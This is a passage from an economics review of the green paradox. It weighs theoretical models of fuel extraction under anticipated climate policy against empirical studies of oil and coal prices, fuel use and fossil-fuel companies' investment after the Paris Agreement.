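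In *Is there really a green paradox?*, van der Ploeg and Withagen (2012) find that, in their model, the prospect of a cheaper substitute for fossil fuels always raises current emissions if governments do not tax carbon. This harms the climate overall if the substitute is still so expensive that owners eventually extract all their fuel. The prospect of a cheaper substitute may help the climate if the substitute is cheap enough relative to the combined cost of extracting the last of the fuel and the climate damage from burning it. A small clean energy subsidy can therefore harm the climate even when a larger one would help.

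Hoel's later work, as Di Maria and colleagues summarise it, extends the argument to carbon taxes. When extraction costs rise rather than stay constant, a wider range of tax paths postpones emissions. Hoel also lets companies decide how much to invest in alternative energy, and then there may be no green paradox at all, as long as extraction costs do not rise too quickly as the fuel runs down. Di Maria and colleagues conclude that the paradox becomes less likely as the models become more realistic, but they do not think this rules out the weak version.

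Sinn accepts the logic but doubts that anyone can rely on it. Whether owners would leave fuel in the ground depends on technology and tastes in the distant future, which he argues nobody can know today. The same uncertainty affects his own assumption that owners will eventually sell everything. And not much fuel has to stay underground to offset early selling. In the earlier example, a fall of 5.5 units in later sales was enough to offset 5 units sold early.

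### Why an existing well cannot run faster

Pressure in an underground reservoir pushes oil to the surface, and it falls as the oil comes out. A new well therefore produces a lot at first and less every year. The two-period model used so far leaves this out and assumes that owners can extract as much as they like in either period.

Anderson, Kellogg and Salant (2018), in *Hotelling under Pressure*, found that output from existing wells in Texas does not respond to oil prices, but drilling of new wells does, strongly. Their data cover 1990 to 2007, according to NBER's *Oil Prices and Production* (2014), a summary of an earlier version. In 1998 and 1999, oil was very cheap, and contracts for later delivery implied that its price would rise faster than the interest rate. Under the simple Hotelling rule, owners should then have stopped pumping and waited, but they kept their wells running at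 full capacity.

Their choice makes sense because pressure limits the flow. An owner who shuts a well cannot sell all the oil held back on the day the price peaks. The well releases it gradually over its remaining life, including years when its present value may be lower than when the owner shut the well. So owners almost always do best by letting the well run at its limit, which leaves them no spare capacity to raise output if a government announces a carbon tax. They can inject water or gas to keep the pressure up, but that requires further investment.

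Anderson and colleagues therefore apply the Hotelling rule to drilling. The owner of an undrilled site decides when to drill, and will wait only if the profit from drilling rises at the rate of interest. An owner who wants to sell fuel before a policy starts must drill sooner, which means paying for a well that may still be producing when the policy takes effect.

How much a future ban on oil sales lowers the value of drilling today depends on how quickly the well runs down. Kellogg uses a decline of 8 per cent a year for conventional wells and 30 per cent for shale wells, where companies fracture dense rock to release the oil. At those rates, a conventional well produces 34 per cent of its oil in the first five years and a shale well 83 per cent. Suppose a new rule will end all oil sales in ten years, the price stays constant until then, and companies discount income at 9 per cent a year.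 The rule lowers the value of a conventional well drilled today by about 18 per cent, but that of a shale well by only about 1 per cent.

Buyers of fuel face limits too. Di Maria and colleagues point out that most coal goes to power stations and most oil to transport, and they argue that constraints on demand can keep the early rise in emissions small. A power company cannot burn more coal than its plants can take, however cheap the coal becomes, and it will hesitate to build another plant for a few years of cheap coal.

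### When falling demand stops new drilling

Kellogg combines the incentive to sell early with the reluctance to invest in a single model of the world oil market. Companies in the model keep drilling until the cost of one more well, *c*, reaches

*c* = *θ* − *μ*,

where *θ* is the present value of the oil the well will produce and *μ* is the scarcity rent on an undrilled site. If the oil price *P* is constant, each unit of new capacity is worth *P* / (*r* + *λ*), where *r* is the discount rate and *λ* is the rate at which output declines.

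An expected fall in demand lowers both *θ* and *μ*. With a lower *μ*, the owner gives up less by drilling now, which is the green paradox. With a lower *θ*, the well earns less over its life, which is the divestment effect. Suppose the oil from a new well is worth $60 a barrel and the rent is $4, so companies drill wells that cost up to $56 a barrel. If news about future demand eliminates the rent and lowers the value of the oil to $52, the limit drops to $52 and they drill less. If the rent had started at $31, the same news would have raised the limit from $29 to $52, and they would have drilled far more.

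These two rents are close to those Kellogg calculates for actual producers. He divides the industry into four groups and chooses their costs so that the model matches prices and output in 2023. At an oil price of about $82 a barrel, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, the low-cost core of the oil exporters' group OPEC, earn a scarcity rent of $30.88 a barrel. The other three groups, which are the remaining members of OPEC and its allies, conventional producers elsewhere, and shale producers, each earn less than $4 a barrel.

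Kellogg then lets demand for oil shrink steadily until it reaches zero after 75 years. To isolate the effect of anticipation, he runs the model twice. In one run, producers foresee the whole decline. In the other, they believe at every date that demand will stop falling, so each drop surprises them. Anticipation cuts total extraction by 4.8 per cent, from 1,244 billion barrels to 1,185 billion. Even in the first period, before demand has fallen, producers who foresee the decline drill slightly less than those who don't.

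Responses vary widely around the average. Conventional producers outside the OPEC core cut back most, because their wells last a long time and their rents are small. Shale producers hardly react, because they have little rent to protect and their wells pay off quickly. The three core OPEC countries extract more than they would without foresight, partly to protect their rents and partly because their competitors produce less.

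Kellogg repeats the exercise under many other assumptions, and the table gives the effect of anticipation under some of them. The last column discounts future extraction at 3 per cent a year, so early emissions count more.

| Version of the model | Effect on total extraction | Effect on discounted extraction |
|---|---|---|
| Main version | −4.8% | −2.7% |
| Reserves of 2,602 billion barrels instead of 1,624 billion | −7.9% | −5.5% |
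| Reserves of 1,283 billion barrels | +4.6% | +3.6% |
| Every producer discounts at 9% | −6.8% | −4.8% |
| Every producer discounts at 3% | +3.5% | +5.6% |
| Investments pay off at once | +2.3% | +3.0% |
| Investments pay off at once and every producer discounts at 3% | +11.0% | +12.2% |
| Demand reaches zero in 50 years | −8.5% | −6.4% |
| Demand reaches zero in 100 years | +0.1% | +0.4% |
| Demand starts to fall five years later | −3.5% | −1.5% |
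| 15% of demand remains | −1.0% | −2.5% |

Anticipation has a large harmful effect only if companies recover their investments immediately and all of them, including private firms and governments with poor credit, discount the future about as little as buyers of American government debt do. Kellogg considers both conditions unlikely. The argument is weaker on reserves. Lowering the reserve estimate by about a fifth, to a published figure that leaves out undiscovered fields, turns a reduction of 4.8 per cent into an increase of 4.6 per cent. Kellogg replies that official estimates of the world's oil are higher than his, which would favour the divestment effect.

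The version in which 15 per cent of demand remains addresses Sinn's claim that some uses, such as aviation, will always need fossil fuel. In this version, Sinn is right that owners sell almost everything (1,586 of the 1,624 billion barrels). But they take hundreds of years to do so, and anticipation still lowers extraction slightly.

A five-year delay before demand starts to fall is closer to the usual case of a law with an implementation lag. The green paradox occurs for the first few years. Companies drill more, because a well drilled today will have produced much of its oil by the time demand drops, and the oil price falls. They cut back as the date approaches, and over the whole period anticipation still reduces extraction. If every producer discounts at 9 per cent, even the early increase in drilling disappears. The oil price at the start of the fifth year is then $84.50 a barrel, compared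 with $83.18 if demand is not going to fall.

These percentages measure only the effect of foresight. Overall, falling demand lowers discounted extraction in every version of Kellogg's model. Discounted extraction is 18.9 per cent lower in the main version than if demand had held up, and at least 5.8 per cent lower in the others. If discounted extraction is a fair measure of discounted damage, falling demand does not harm the climate overall in any version, so there is no strong green paradox in his results.

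Kellogg also models another way a green paradox could arise, in which the core OPEC countries stop limiting their output because they expect the market to shrink. In that case, anticipation lowers total extraction by only 2.3 per cent and raises discounted extraction by 0.7 per cent. But his model leaves out exploration and large structures such as deepwater platforms, which take many years to pay off. Including them would strengthen the divestment effect. The model does not cover coal.

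### Coal-fired power stations

For coal, the important investment is the power station that burns it. Low rents give mine owners little reason to extract coal sooner, while a power station needs decades of sales to repay its cost. Divestment should therefore matter more for coal than for oil.

The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Coal phase-out* (2018) reports a study by Nico Bauer and three co-authors that compared the two effects using two models of the world's energy markets. They assumed carbon prices that rise steadily to between $25 and $300 per tonne of carbon dioxide by 2050, with $100 as the middle case, and varied the start date. They looked at how investors and fuel owners in the models behaved in the years before that date.

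In the models, investors begin to withdraw from coal power about ten years before a carbon price takes effect, because a new plant would make money for only part of its life. This lowers emissions by 5 to 20 per cent before the policy starts, with larger cuts for stricter policies. A price of $20 per tonne of carbon dioxide would double the cost of using coal. Oil is much less sensitive, because burning a barrel releases only a little over 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the same price adds less than $9 to its cost. Some owners of large oil reserves do raise production, but the extra emissions are likely to be much smaller than the reduction from coal.

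Anticipation raises emissions on balance if the carbon price starts only around 2050 and is then very low. A low price does little to make new coal plants unprofitable. And because investors start to withdraw about ten years before the price takes effect, a longer delay leaves an early period when oil owners may already be selling faster while power companies are still building coal plants.

### When companies have to search for new reserves

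In Hotelling's model, owners start with a known stock, but oil and gas companies also spend money looking for more. *Climate Policy and The Energy Transition* includes this search, which helps explain why any early rise in extraction in the paper's model is small. In its gradual scenario, a carbon price, a tax on fossil energy and a subsidy for renewables rise together until emissions are about 52 per cent lower, and most of the reduction takes 35 to 40 years.

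The fall in rents that makes owners want to sell sooner also makes finding new reserves less worthwhile. Companies cut exploration spending sharply, so discoveries fall below extraction and the stock of reserves shrinks. They also begin to reduce their fossil fuel equipment early in the transition, and in the long run have about 55 per cent less of it.

The slow, fully foreseen carbon price in the gradual scenario favours those who doubt the green paradox. The model also reproduces long-run averages rather than the speed at which real companies have adjusted, so its estimate of the early rise is less reliable than its account of the mechanism.

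### How defenders of the green paradox reply

Sinn argues that exploration and extraction costs are usually small compared with the rent. Kellogg's results support him for part of the market, since the three core OPEC countries hold about a quarter of the oil in the model and earn a large rent. But the size of that rent depends heavily on Kellogg's assumption that these countries discount future income at only 3 per cent a year. Nobody can observe the true rate, and Kellogg chose 3 per cent because Saudi Arabia can borrow almost as cheaply as the United States. Adelman argued that national oil companies should discount more heavily than private ones, because a country that depends on oil cannot easily spread its risks. If the core countries discount at 9 per cent, like the other producers, anticipation cuts total extraction by 6.8 per cent instead of 4.8 per cent.

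A wide profit margin also does not by itself make an owner rush. Suppose that, in the example where extraction costs 55, a few owners can extract for 5. The others keep the price at 55 in both periods, so the low-cost owners earn 50 a unit whenever they sell. Because 50 now is better than 50 later, they already sell as fast as they can. The tax of 20 in the second period gives them no further reason to hurry, because the price rises to 75 and they still receive 55 after tax. Cheap oil can add to a rush only if its owners are currently holding some of it back. The core OPEC countries do this, both to keep prices up and because they are patient, so the dispute about oil is largely about them.

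Defenders of the green paradox can also point to effects that may offset the emissions cuts from divestment in the power sector. A company that stops building coal plants may run its existing ones harder while it still can. Kellogg cites Andrew McKinley, who makes this argument about American power stations. Fuel owners may also sell dirtier fuels first. In Di Maria, Smulders and van der Werf's model of an announced emissions quota, cleaner fuels become more valuable once the quota binds, because they yield more energy for the same emissions, so owners have a reason to save them until then. Selling dirtier fuels first can raise emissions even if total energy use hardly changes, and this effect doesn't depend on coal being scarce.

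The most important reply is that investors may not believe the policy will last. Paul Ekins, one of Bauer's co-authors, says their results depend on governments being able to commit to strong policies years ahead, on investors believing those commitments, and on carbon prices being the same everywhere. Sinn thinks such commitment is impossible. Investors who expect a carbon price to slip or disappear will go on building coal plants, and each new plant gives its owner a reason to lobby against the policy.

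However, disbelief also weakens the green paradox, because fuel owners who do not expect the policy have no reason to sell ahead of it. Divestment does not require certainty. Suppose that each year there is a 3 per cent chance that a government will permanently end oil sales. In Kellogg's formula, this has the same effect as adding three percentage points to the discount rate, and it lowers the value of a new conventional well by about 15 per cent. Companies would drill less even though the policy might never arrive, just as owners in Sinn's account would sell faster.

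Investors' expectations about what the rule will cover may matter more than whether they believe it will take effect. The divestment effect depends on investors expecting that a plant built today will have to comply when the rule starts. Many laws exempt whatever existed before a cut-off date or give it extra time to comply. If investors expect such a clause, a plant finished before the cut-off becomes more valuable because later competitors will face the rule and it will not. The announcement then gives them a reason to build sooner.

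## Evidence from fuel prices and fuel use

The models give different results because they rest on different assumptions about scarcity rents, discount rates and investors' beliefs, none of which anyone can observe directly. Fuel prices are public and change every day, so several economists have used them to check whether news about future policy moves prices in the direction Sinn predicted. It usually does, but the evidence that people also burned more fuel is much weaker.

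### What a test has to show

A law that everyone expects should have little effect on the oil price on the day it passes, because traders have already taken it into account. A test therefore needs a moment when people changed their expectations of future policy in a direction the researcher can identify.

If owners respond as Sinn expects, news that makes a restriction more likely lowers the price of fuel at once, and buyers use more fuel in the years before the restriction takes effect. A researcher testing this has to rule out other reasons why oil prices might fall when a climate bill becomes more likely to pass. A recession reduces demand for oil and may also change the bill's chances. Cheap oil might itself make the bill easier to pass.

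A test that meets all these conditions still supports only the weak green paradox, because prices from the first year or two cannot show how much fuel will eventually stay in the ground.

### Oil prices and the odds of a climate law

The most detailed test concerns the Waxman-Markey bill. Norman and Schlenker used the bill's 2050 cap in their model of early extraction. From May 2009 to December 2010, users of the website Intrade could bet on whether the United States would establish an emissions trading system by the end of 2010. A contract paid a fixed sum if this happened and nothing otherwise, so its price gives a rough measure of the odds. The odds peaked at 57 per cent when the House of Representatives passed the bill. They later rose by 10 points when a Senate version won support from some Republicans, then fell to zero as the effort failed.

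Norman and Schlenker matched daily changes in these odds with daily changes in the prices of oil futures, contracts that fix a price now for oil delivered in a later month. They used contracts for each of the next 24 months, all of which would have expired before the cap began. Because oil prices tend to rise and fall with the economy, they adjusted for movements in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' share prices. In data from 420 trading days, a rise in the odds from 0 to 100 per cent was associated with futures prices that were 3.4 per cent lower.

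The odds never moved that far, so the figure is an extrapolation from much smaller changes. It is also imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from a fall of about 7 per cent to a very slight rise.

On most days the odds did not change, and a change of a point or less may reflect a single stray bet. Norman and Schlenker therefore repeated the calculation for days with larger changes, first leaving out all other days and then including them but estimating their effect separately.

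| Smallest daily change in the odds | Number of days | Fall in futures, other days left out | Fall in futures, other days kept in |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 420 | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| 1 point | 118 | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| 2 points | 80 | 3.5% | 3.2% |
| 3 points | 56 | 3.9% | 3.8% |
| 4 points | 38 | 6.8% | 4.5% |
| 5 points | 26 | 7.1% | 4.0% |

An effect of 3 to 5 per cent seems better supported than the 7.1 per cent the paper estimates from only the 26 days with the largest changes. The 7.1 per cent is the paper's most striking result and statistically one of its clearest, but the same 26 days are also used to estimate how oil prices normally respond to share prices, and they are a small sample for that. When the other days are included, the estimate is 4.0 per cent.

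Norman and Schlenker think it unlikely that oil prices influenced the odds instead, because the largest changes in the odds mostly followed scheduled political negotiations. They also cite a long *New Yorker* account of how the Senate bill failed, which never mentions oil prices. When they compared each day's oil price with the next day's odds, the estimated effect shrank to 0.9 per cent, which is indistinguishable from zero.

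Norman and Schlenker's result depends on the dates in their Intrade data being right, since the effect disappears when they move the odds by a day. Derek Lemoine and Kyle Meng, two economists who had worked with the data before, each supplied a copy, and the dates in the two copies differ by one day. Norman and Schlenker use Meng's dates.

The betting market was also very small. On days when anyone traded, the median volume was 12 contracts. Over three successive days in May 2009, the odds fell by 10 points, rose by 20 and fell by 10. In March 2010, they rose by 5 points on a day when the *New York Times* reported that emissions trading was losing its standing as the energy policy of choice. Norman and Schlenker acknowledge that they do not know which news the bettors were reacting to. Using only the busier trading days gives an estimate of 4.1 per cent, but the margin of error is too wide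 to rule out no effect. Random errors in the odds would normally make a real effect look smaller, so thin trading is a better reason to doubt the size of the effect than its direction.

### Later deliveries, oil stocks and metals

Most shocks to the oil price fade. A cold winter raises the price of oil for delivery next month but hardly affects the price for delivery in two years. Between 1990 and 2022, about 95 per cent of a change in the current price carried over to the one-month contract and only 13 per cent to the 24-month contract. A climate law, by contrast, should alter the whole future path of prices.

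The response to the betting odds fits this prediction, as it grows slightly with the distance of the contract. Norman and Schlenker suggest that the effect builds up because companies need time to drill new wells. They also note that price changes of all kinds lasted longer while Congress debated the bill, with 58 per cent carrying over to the 24-month contract. This longer persistence is weaker evidence, because any lasting change in the oil market, such as faster growth in Asia, would have the same effect.

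Oil stocks help distinguish a rush to sell from a drop in demand. A drop in demand lowers the price and leaves unsold oil in storage, whereas traders who expect lower prices later have less reason to hold oil, so prices and stocks fall together. Norman and Schlenker found prices and stocks falling together in weekly American data. A rise in the odds from 0 to 100 per cent goes with stocks about 4.8 per cent lower, but this estimate rests on 85 weeks and is about as imprecise as the price result.

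A climate law might also lower oil prices by slowing the economy. A slowdown would also reduce demand for metals, so Norman and Schlenker ran the same test on copper, aluminium and steel. None of their prices responded clearly to the odds. Copper is the most useful comparison because its price normally moves with share prices as much as oil's does. Its estimated fall is 1.6 per cent, but the margin of error is wide enough that a fall as large as oil's remains possible. Steel prices hardly follow share prices, so they reveal little about expected growth. Adding a measure of expected share prices eight months ahead barely changed the oil result, which is further evidence against a slowdown as the explanation.

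### Court rulings and newspaper coverage

Norman and Schlenker also studied two legal surprises without using betting odds. On 24 June 2015, in a case brought by the environmental group Urgenda, a Dutch court ordered the government to cut emissions to at least 25 per cent below their 1990 level by the end of 2020. Oil futures fell by 0.5 to 0.9 per cent more that day than share prices would predict. On 6 December 2006, newspapers reported that Justice Anthony Kennedy, the swing vote on the US Supreme Court, seemed to favour the states suing the Environmental Protection Agency over carbon dioxide from cars. Oil futures fell by about 0.5 per cent.

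The Netherlands uses too little oil for the ruling to matter much by itself, so it could explain the price change only if traders expected similar rulings elsewhere. Norman and Schlenker calculate that the price change would match their main result if the ruling raised the chance of cuts on the scale of Waxman-Markey by 12 to 20 percentage points. That seems a large increase for a ruling by one national court. Oil prices also often move by more than half a per cent in a day for unrelated reasons, and each of these results is based on a single day. The two cases are consistent with the main result but add little evidence for it.

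Their last test covers several decades and uses an index of how often ten American newspapers wrote about international climate negotiations. In months when coverage was one standard deviation above average, oil futures fell about 0.8 per cent. Coverage of renewable energy policy had no clear effect. Norman and Schlenker suggest that a subsidy for renewables lowers the future price of fossil fuel but may also replace stricter limits, and the two effects cancel out.

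News coverage is a crude measure of expected policy. The index peaked during the 2009 Copenhagen conference, which failed to produce a binding treaty, and also rose when the United States announced its withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement. Using a related index, Gavriilidis, Känzig and colleagues (2026), in *The Macroeconomic Effects of Climate Policy Uncertainty*, find the opposite result for prices, with greater uncertainty about American climate policy raising commodity prices and lowering emissions. Their index measures how unsure people are about future policy, while the green paradox concerns how strict people expect it to be. But congressional debates and treaty announcements often change both, so monthly news coverage cannot easily separate them.

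### From cheaper oil to higher consumption

Norman and Schlenker measured prices and stocks but not how much oil the world burned. They multiplied the 3.4 per cent fall in price by a demand elasticity of 0.6, taken from earlier research, to estimate that the bill's passage would have raised world oil use by 2 per cent. In an earlier version of the paper, they put the increase at 2 to 4 per cent.

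Norman and Schlenker apply an elasticity of 0.6 to consumption in the year of the bill's passage, but that figure describes buyers who have had time to change their cars and heating systems. With the short-run elasticity of 0.26 that they use for a different calculation, the bill would have raised oil use in the first year by only about 0.9 per cent.

The other calculation covers the debate itself, when the possibility that the bill would pass kept oil slightly cheaper. Norman and Schlenker multiply each day's odds by the price effect and the short-run elasticity, then add up the results. The total is 8 million tonnes of extra oil in the paper's introduction and 10 million in its main text, or roughly one day of world consumption. Spread over the 20 months of betting, this is an increase of less than 0.2 per cent.

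All of these estimates concern the near term. Norman and Schlenker see no conflict between their results and Kellogg's finding that anticipation can reduce total extraction, because traders buy and sell few futures for delivery more than two years ahead. Prices can fall over those two years even if producers drill less later.

### Coal before the Acid Rain Program

Testing the effect on actual fuel use requires a law that passed and took effect much later. *Should we be worried about the green paradox?* (Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf, 2014) examines the US Acid Rain Program, which limited sulphur dioxide from power stations. President George H. W. Bush signed it into law in November 1990, and it took effect for the dirtiest plants in January 1995. Coal was the main source of these emissions, and power stations bought more than 90 per cent of the coal that American mines produced. Mine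 owners therefore had four years' notice that power stations would want less coal, especially high-sulphur coal.

The green paradox implies that between 1990 and 1995 coal prices should have fallen, and power stations should have burned more coal and switched towards high-sulphur coal, whose owners had the most to lose by waiting. Di Maria and colleagues tested these predictions with coal delivery records. They compared the power stations that faced the new limit in 1995 with newer ones that already had to meet federal standards and so had less freedom to burn more or dirtier coal.

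They found strong evidence that prices fell. High-sulphur coal also became cheaper relative to low-sulphur coal, as the theory predicts, although this would also happen if power stations simply began to prefer cleaner coal. The evidence on quantities is mixed. In an earlier version of the study, Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf (2012) found no statistically clear increase in coal use across all the plants, but they did find an increase at plants that could easily change how they bought coal. Plants did not switch to dirtier coal and, if anything, used short-term purchases to get cleaner coal.

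Cheaper coal had little effect for several reasons. Most power stations bought coal under contracts that averaged about ten years, and both sides largely kept to them when market prices changed. Short-term purchases grew from about 10 per cent to 20 per cent of transactions, so a lower market price affected only a small part of what plants paid. Plants also had little control over how much electricity they produced. State rules obliged them to meet local demand, and many coal plants already ran as close to full capacity as possible. Regulators tied electricity prices to costs, which reduced the profit a company could make from cheap fuel.

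Some states also required power companies to get their plans for the new law approved in advance. Plants in those states lowered the sulphur content of their coal before they had to, perhaps to avoid trouble with the regulator. Railway deregulation had also made it cheaper to bring low-sulphur coal from the western states to the Midwest.

Falling rail costs also complicate the price result. Di Maria and colleagues studied the delivered price of coal, which includes transport, and real freight charges fell considerably in the late 1980s and 1990s. Norman and Schlenker add that comparing prices before and after a law can miss the moment when traders learned of it. The government proposed the programme in the summer of 1989, more than a year before it became law, so some of the effect may have come earlier.

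The study is still the best evidence on what buyers do during an implementation lag, but it does not prove that they will always respond so little. A power company in a competitive electricity market has more choice over when to run its plants, and may burn more coal when coal is cheap.

### The collapse of the Senate bill

If the prospect of a climate law lowers fuel prices, prices should rise when that prospect disappears. *Green Expectations* (Lemoine 2017) tests this using the end of the Senate's effort to pass a climate bill in April 2010. The bill needed 60 votes, which required the support of at least one Republican. Lindsey Graham, a Republican from South Carolina, was helping to write it and planned to present it with two colleagues on Monday 26 April, but he withdrew on the Saturday before. He objected to the Senate leadership's decision to take up immigration first, and was angry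 that the White House had linked him to a tax on petrol.

In an earlier version of the paper, Lemoine (2013) uses news reports and later accounts to show that even the bill's other sponsors did not expect this. Markets were closed over the weekend, so any effect should appear between Friday's and Monday's closing prices. Coal futures for delivery in the following months rose by about 2 per cent more than usual, and those for late 2011 by about 1 per cent. For most contracts, rises that large occurred on fewer than one day in ten in the surrounding months. Natural gas futures showed no clear change. The green paradox implies a less definite effect on gas prices, because a carbon price makes gas more expensive to use but also leads power companies to use it in place of coal.

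The published paper attributes the rise in coal prices mainly to storage. When the bill seemed likely to fail, companies expected coal to be worth more in the future, so they had more reason to keep it in stock. By the same logic, they had a reason to run down their stocks while the bill was pending. Lemoine estimates that the legislative process may have added more than 12 million tons of carbon dioxide emissions by April 2010, or about 0.2 per cent of annual US emissions.

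Norman and Schlenker object that the Deepwater Horizon oil spill began in the same week, which makes it hard to tell which event moved fuel prices. The objection is more serious for oil than for coal, and Lemoine's result changes little when he allows for movements in the prices of oil and other commodities. Norman and Schlenker also question when the market learned of Graham's decision. Coal prices rose almost as much on the Friday before he withdrew as on the Monday after. Lemoine thinks expectations had already begun to shift, because the dispute over immigration became public late that week. That is plausible, but it makes the timing of the news less exact.

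Lemoine avoided using betting odds to measure the effect, partly because few people traded the contracts and partly because bettors might look at fuel prices before betting. Norman and Schlenker's results for coal differ sharply from his. Intrade's odds fell by about 8 points between the Thursday and the Monday. If that fall raised coal prices by 2 per cent, a change in the odds from 0 to 100 per cent would change prices by about 25 per cent at the same rate. Norman and Schlenker estimate an effect of 1 per cent over the whole period, indistinguishable from zero, and 5.5 per cent on the 26 days with the largest changes. They suggest that air quality rules already limited future coal use so much that a climate law would have added little.

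Either Graham's withdrawal was a much bigger shock than the odds suggested, or other news helped to raise coal prices that weekend. Both studies found an effect in the same direction, but they examined the same failed bill, and their estimates of the effect's size differ widely.

### Subsidies for biofuel

The evidence so far concerns limits on fossil fuel, but the green paradox also predicts that owners will extract sooner if they expect a cheaper substitute. *US biofuels subsidies and CO2 emissions* (Grafton, Kompas and colleagues, 2014) looked for this effect in American data from 1981 to 2011. The United States subsidised biofuel, mostly ethanol, throughout that period. An earlier paper, *Substitution between biofuels and fossil fuels* (Grafton, Kompas and Long, 2012), showed that a subsidy can speed up or slow down extraction, depending on the conditions.

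Canary Media's *Do U.S. biofuel subsidies speed up oil production?*, an interview with Quentin Grafton, reports that each 1 per cent increase in biofuel production was associated with a 0.04 per cent increase in fossil fuel extraction. Grafton called the evidence "a slam dunk", though he said the effect was not large. At that rate, a tenfold increase in biofuel production would be associated with about 10 per cent more extraction.

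Grafton and colleagues then ask whether the extra fossil fuel cancelled out the benefit of the biofuel. They calculate that replacing petrol with biofuel must cut emissions by at least 26 per cent per unit for the policy to help in the short run, and by at least 57 per cent once long-run effects are included. They cite an estimate of about 13 per cent for ethanol, including the effects of converting land to grow it. By this measure, ethanol subsidies increased emissions. They call this a strong green paradox, although they compare net emissions and Gerlagh's definition of the term concerns total discounted damage.

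The link between biofuel and extraction may have other explanations. High demand for fuel raises both, and, as Norman and Schlenker point out, governments may find it easier to introduce a subsidy when demand is high. The study also uses annual biofuel production, so it does not directly measure what oil companies expected. Even if oil companies anticipate nothing, a subsidy can increase total fuel use by making fuel cheaper for drivers now. Allaire and Brown emphasise this price effect in *The Green Paradox of U.S. Biofuel Subsidies*, and they also doubt that ethanol subsidies serve climate goals. Their reasons for doubt apply whether or not oil companies were hurrying to sell.

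### Why prices move more than quantities

The two climate-bill studies and the coal study found lower prices when people expected stricter rules, but changes in fuel use were small, uncertain or inferred from prices. This is partly because changes in fuel use are harder to measure. Norman and Schlenker had 10,080 daily observations of futures prices but only 85 weeks of data on oil stocks. An increase in world oil use of less than 0.2 per cent would be almost impossible to separate from the effects of weather and economic growth.

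Buyers are also slow to respond to price changes. With a short-run elasticity of 0.26, they will buy 1 per cent more oil only if the price falls by nearly 4 per cent, so a small amount of extra supply noticeably lowers the price. Power stations before the Acid Rain Program could respond even less, because contracts fixed most of their purchases and they could not sell much more electricity.

Sellers cannot raise output quickly either. Anderson and colleagues found in Texas that existing wells already run at full capacity. In the first months, most of the extra oil therefore has to come from storage, which can supply it only for a limited time. When the price falls and consumption hardly changes, the lower price mainly transfers money from fuel owners to buyers and does the climate little harm.

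Buyers can adjust more over several years, so the elasticity rises towards 0.6. But the extra oil then has to come from new wells, and a lower price gives companies less reason to drill them.

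## Evidence from oil and gas companies' investment

Companies pay for new wells before any oil flows, so their spending shows how they expect future policy to affect them. News of stricter policy should lead them to invest more for a while if the incentive to sell early is stronger than the divestment effect, and less if the divestment effect is stronger.

Several economists have looked for such a change after the Paris Agreement, the climate treaty that 195 parties adopted on 12 December 2015. The agreement made stricter national policies more likely, though it did not itself tax or ban any fuel. Two studies of what fossil fuel companies did next reach opposite conclusions.

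### Comparing changes between two groups

Oil companies invested far less after 2015 than before, but the price of oil had also roughly halved. To separate the two causes, both studies use difference-in-differences. This method measures how much investment changed in a group that the event should affect strongly, then subtracts the change in a group that it should affect less.

*The Impact of Climate Policy on Oil and Gas Investment* (Bogmans, Pescatori and Prifti, 2023) uses data in which the average oil and gas company invested $3.5 billion a year from 2012 to 2015 and $1.8 billion a year from 2016 to 2019, a fall of 49 per cent. The average company in other industries cut its investment by 9 per cent. The difference of 40 percentage points is the effect of the Paris Agreement only if investment in both groups would have changed by the same proportion without the agreement. That is hard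 to believe without further adjustments, because oil prices were collapsing.

To identify which companies expect climate policy to affect them, both studies use a measure that Sautner and three co-authors built from transcripts of earnings calls, in which the managers of listed companies discuss their results with financial analysts. An algorithm counts two-word phrases about climate change, such as "carbon tax", and a company's "exposure" is their share of all two-word phrases in its calls. Phrases about climate policy make up only about 0.01 per cent of the total in oil and gas companies' calls.

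### Lower investment across the industry

Bogmans and colleagues compare up to 117 listed oil and gas companies with up to 1,500 companies outside the energy sector. After adjusting for oil prices and for each company's size and finances, they find that oil and gas companies' investment fell by 22.6 per cent relative to that of the other companies after the Paris Agreement. They regard this as an upper bound on the agreement's effect. The boom in American shale oil may also have lowered the prices that companies expected many years ahead, and adjusting for the current price does not remove that effect.

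They therefore prefer a second estimate, which uses each company's exposure to climate policy and adjusts for anything that affected all oil and gas companies equally in a given year. Among oil and gas companies, a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure is associated with about 3 per cent less investment. In other industries, it is associated with 4.9 per cent more, perhaps because many of those companies see the energy transition as an opportunity.

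Bogmans and colleagues then multiply this effect by the change in each oil and gas company's exposure between 2015 and 2019, weight the results by how much each company invested in 2015, and add them up. The total is a 6.5 per cent fall in the group's investment. Extending the calculation to 2021 gives a fall of 12.7 per cent. European companies account for much of the effect, because talk of climate policy increased most in their calls.

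The paper interprets the fall as the divestment effect. If so, oil prices should rise before a policy starts, because output shrinks while demand holds steady. Norman and Schlenker found the opposite in futures prices, but they studied a bill that Congress debated several years earlier.

### Higher investment by the more exposed companies

In *Burn now or never?*, Adolfsen, Heissel and colleagues compare fossil fuel companies only with one another. Their sample covers 103 listed companies from 2010 to 2021, which earn 78 per cent of the revenue of all listed fossil fuel companies in their database. They split the companies into two equal groups by how much their earnings calls dealt with climate change before the Paris Agreement. They measure investment as a share of the value of the buildings and equipment a company already owns.

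After the Paris Agreement, investment by the more exposed companies rose by 30 to 40 per cent relative to investment by the less exposed ones. The extra money appears to have gone into fossil fuels. Among the companies whose spending Adolfsen and colleagues could break down, the more exposed ones' investment in fossil fuel exploration rose by about 80 per cent relative to that of the less exposed ones, and other investment showed no difference. The more exposed companies' carbon emissions per dollar of assets also rose relative to those of the less exposed group. Adolfsen and colleagues conclude that companies which expected stricter rules hurried to extract, as the green paradox predicts.

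But "more" here means a smaller cut. In their simplest estimate, investment changed as follows, with each group's level before Paris set to 100.

| Group | Before Paris | After Paris |
|---|---|---|
| Less exposed companies | 100 | 46 |
| More exposed companies | 100 | 64 |

After Paris, the second group's investment is 39 per cent higher than the first group's, even though it has fallen by more than a third. If investment by companies in other industries had stayed at 100, a comparison with them would show that the average fossil fuel company had cut investment by 45 per cent. The same figures can therefore show a large fall in the industry's investment and a large rise in the second group's investment relative to the first's.

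This reconciles Adolfsen and colleagues' result with the 22.6 per cent fall, but less easily with the 6.5 per cent estimate, which has the opposite sign to their result even though it also comes from comparing oil and gas companies with one another.

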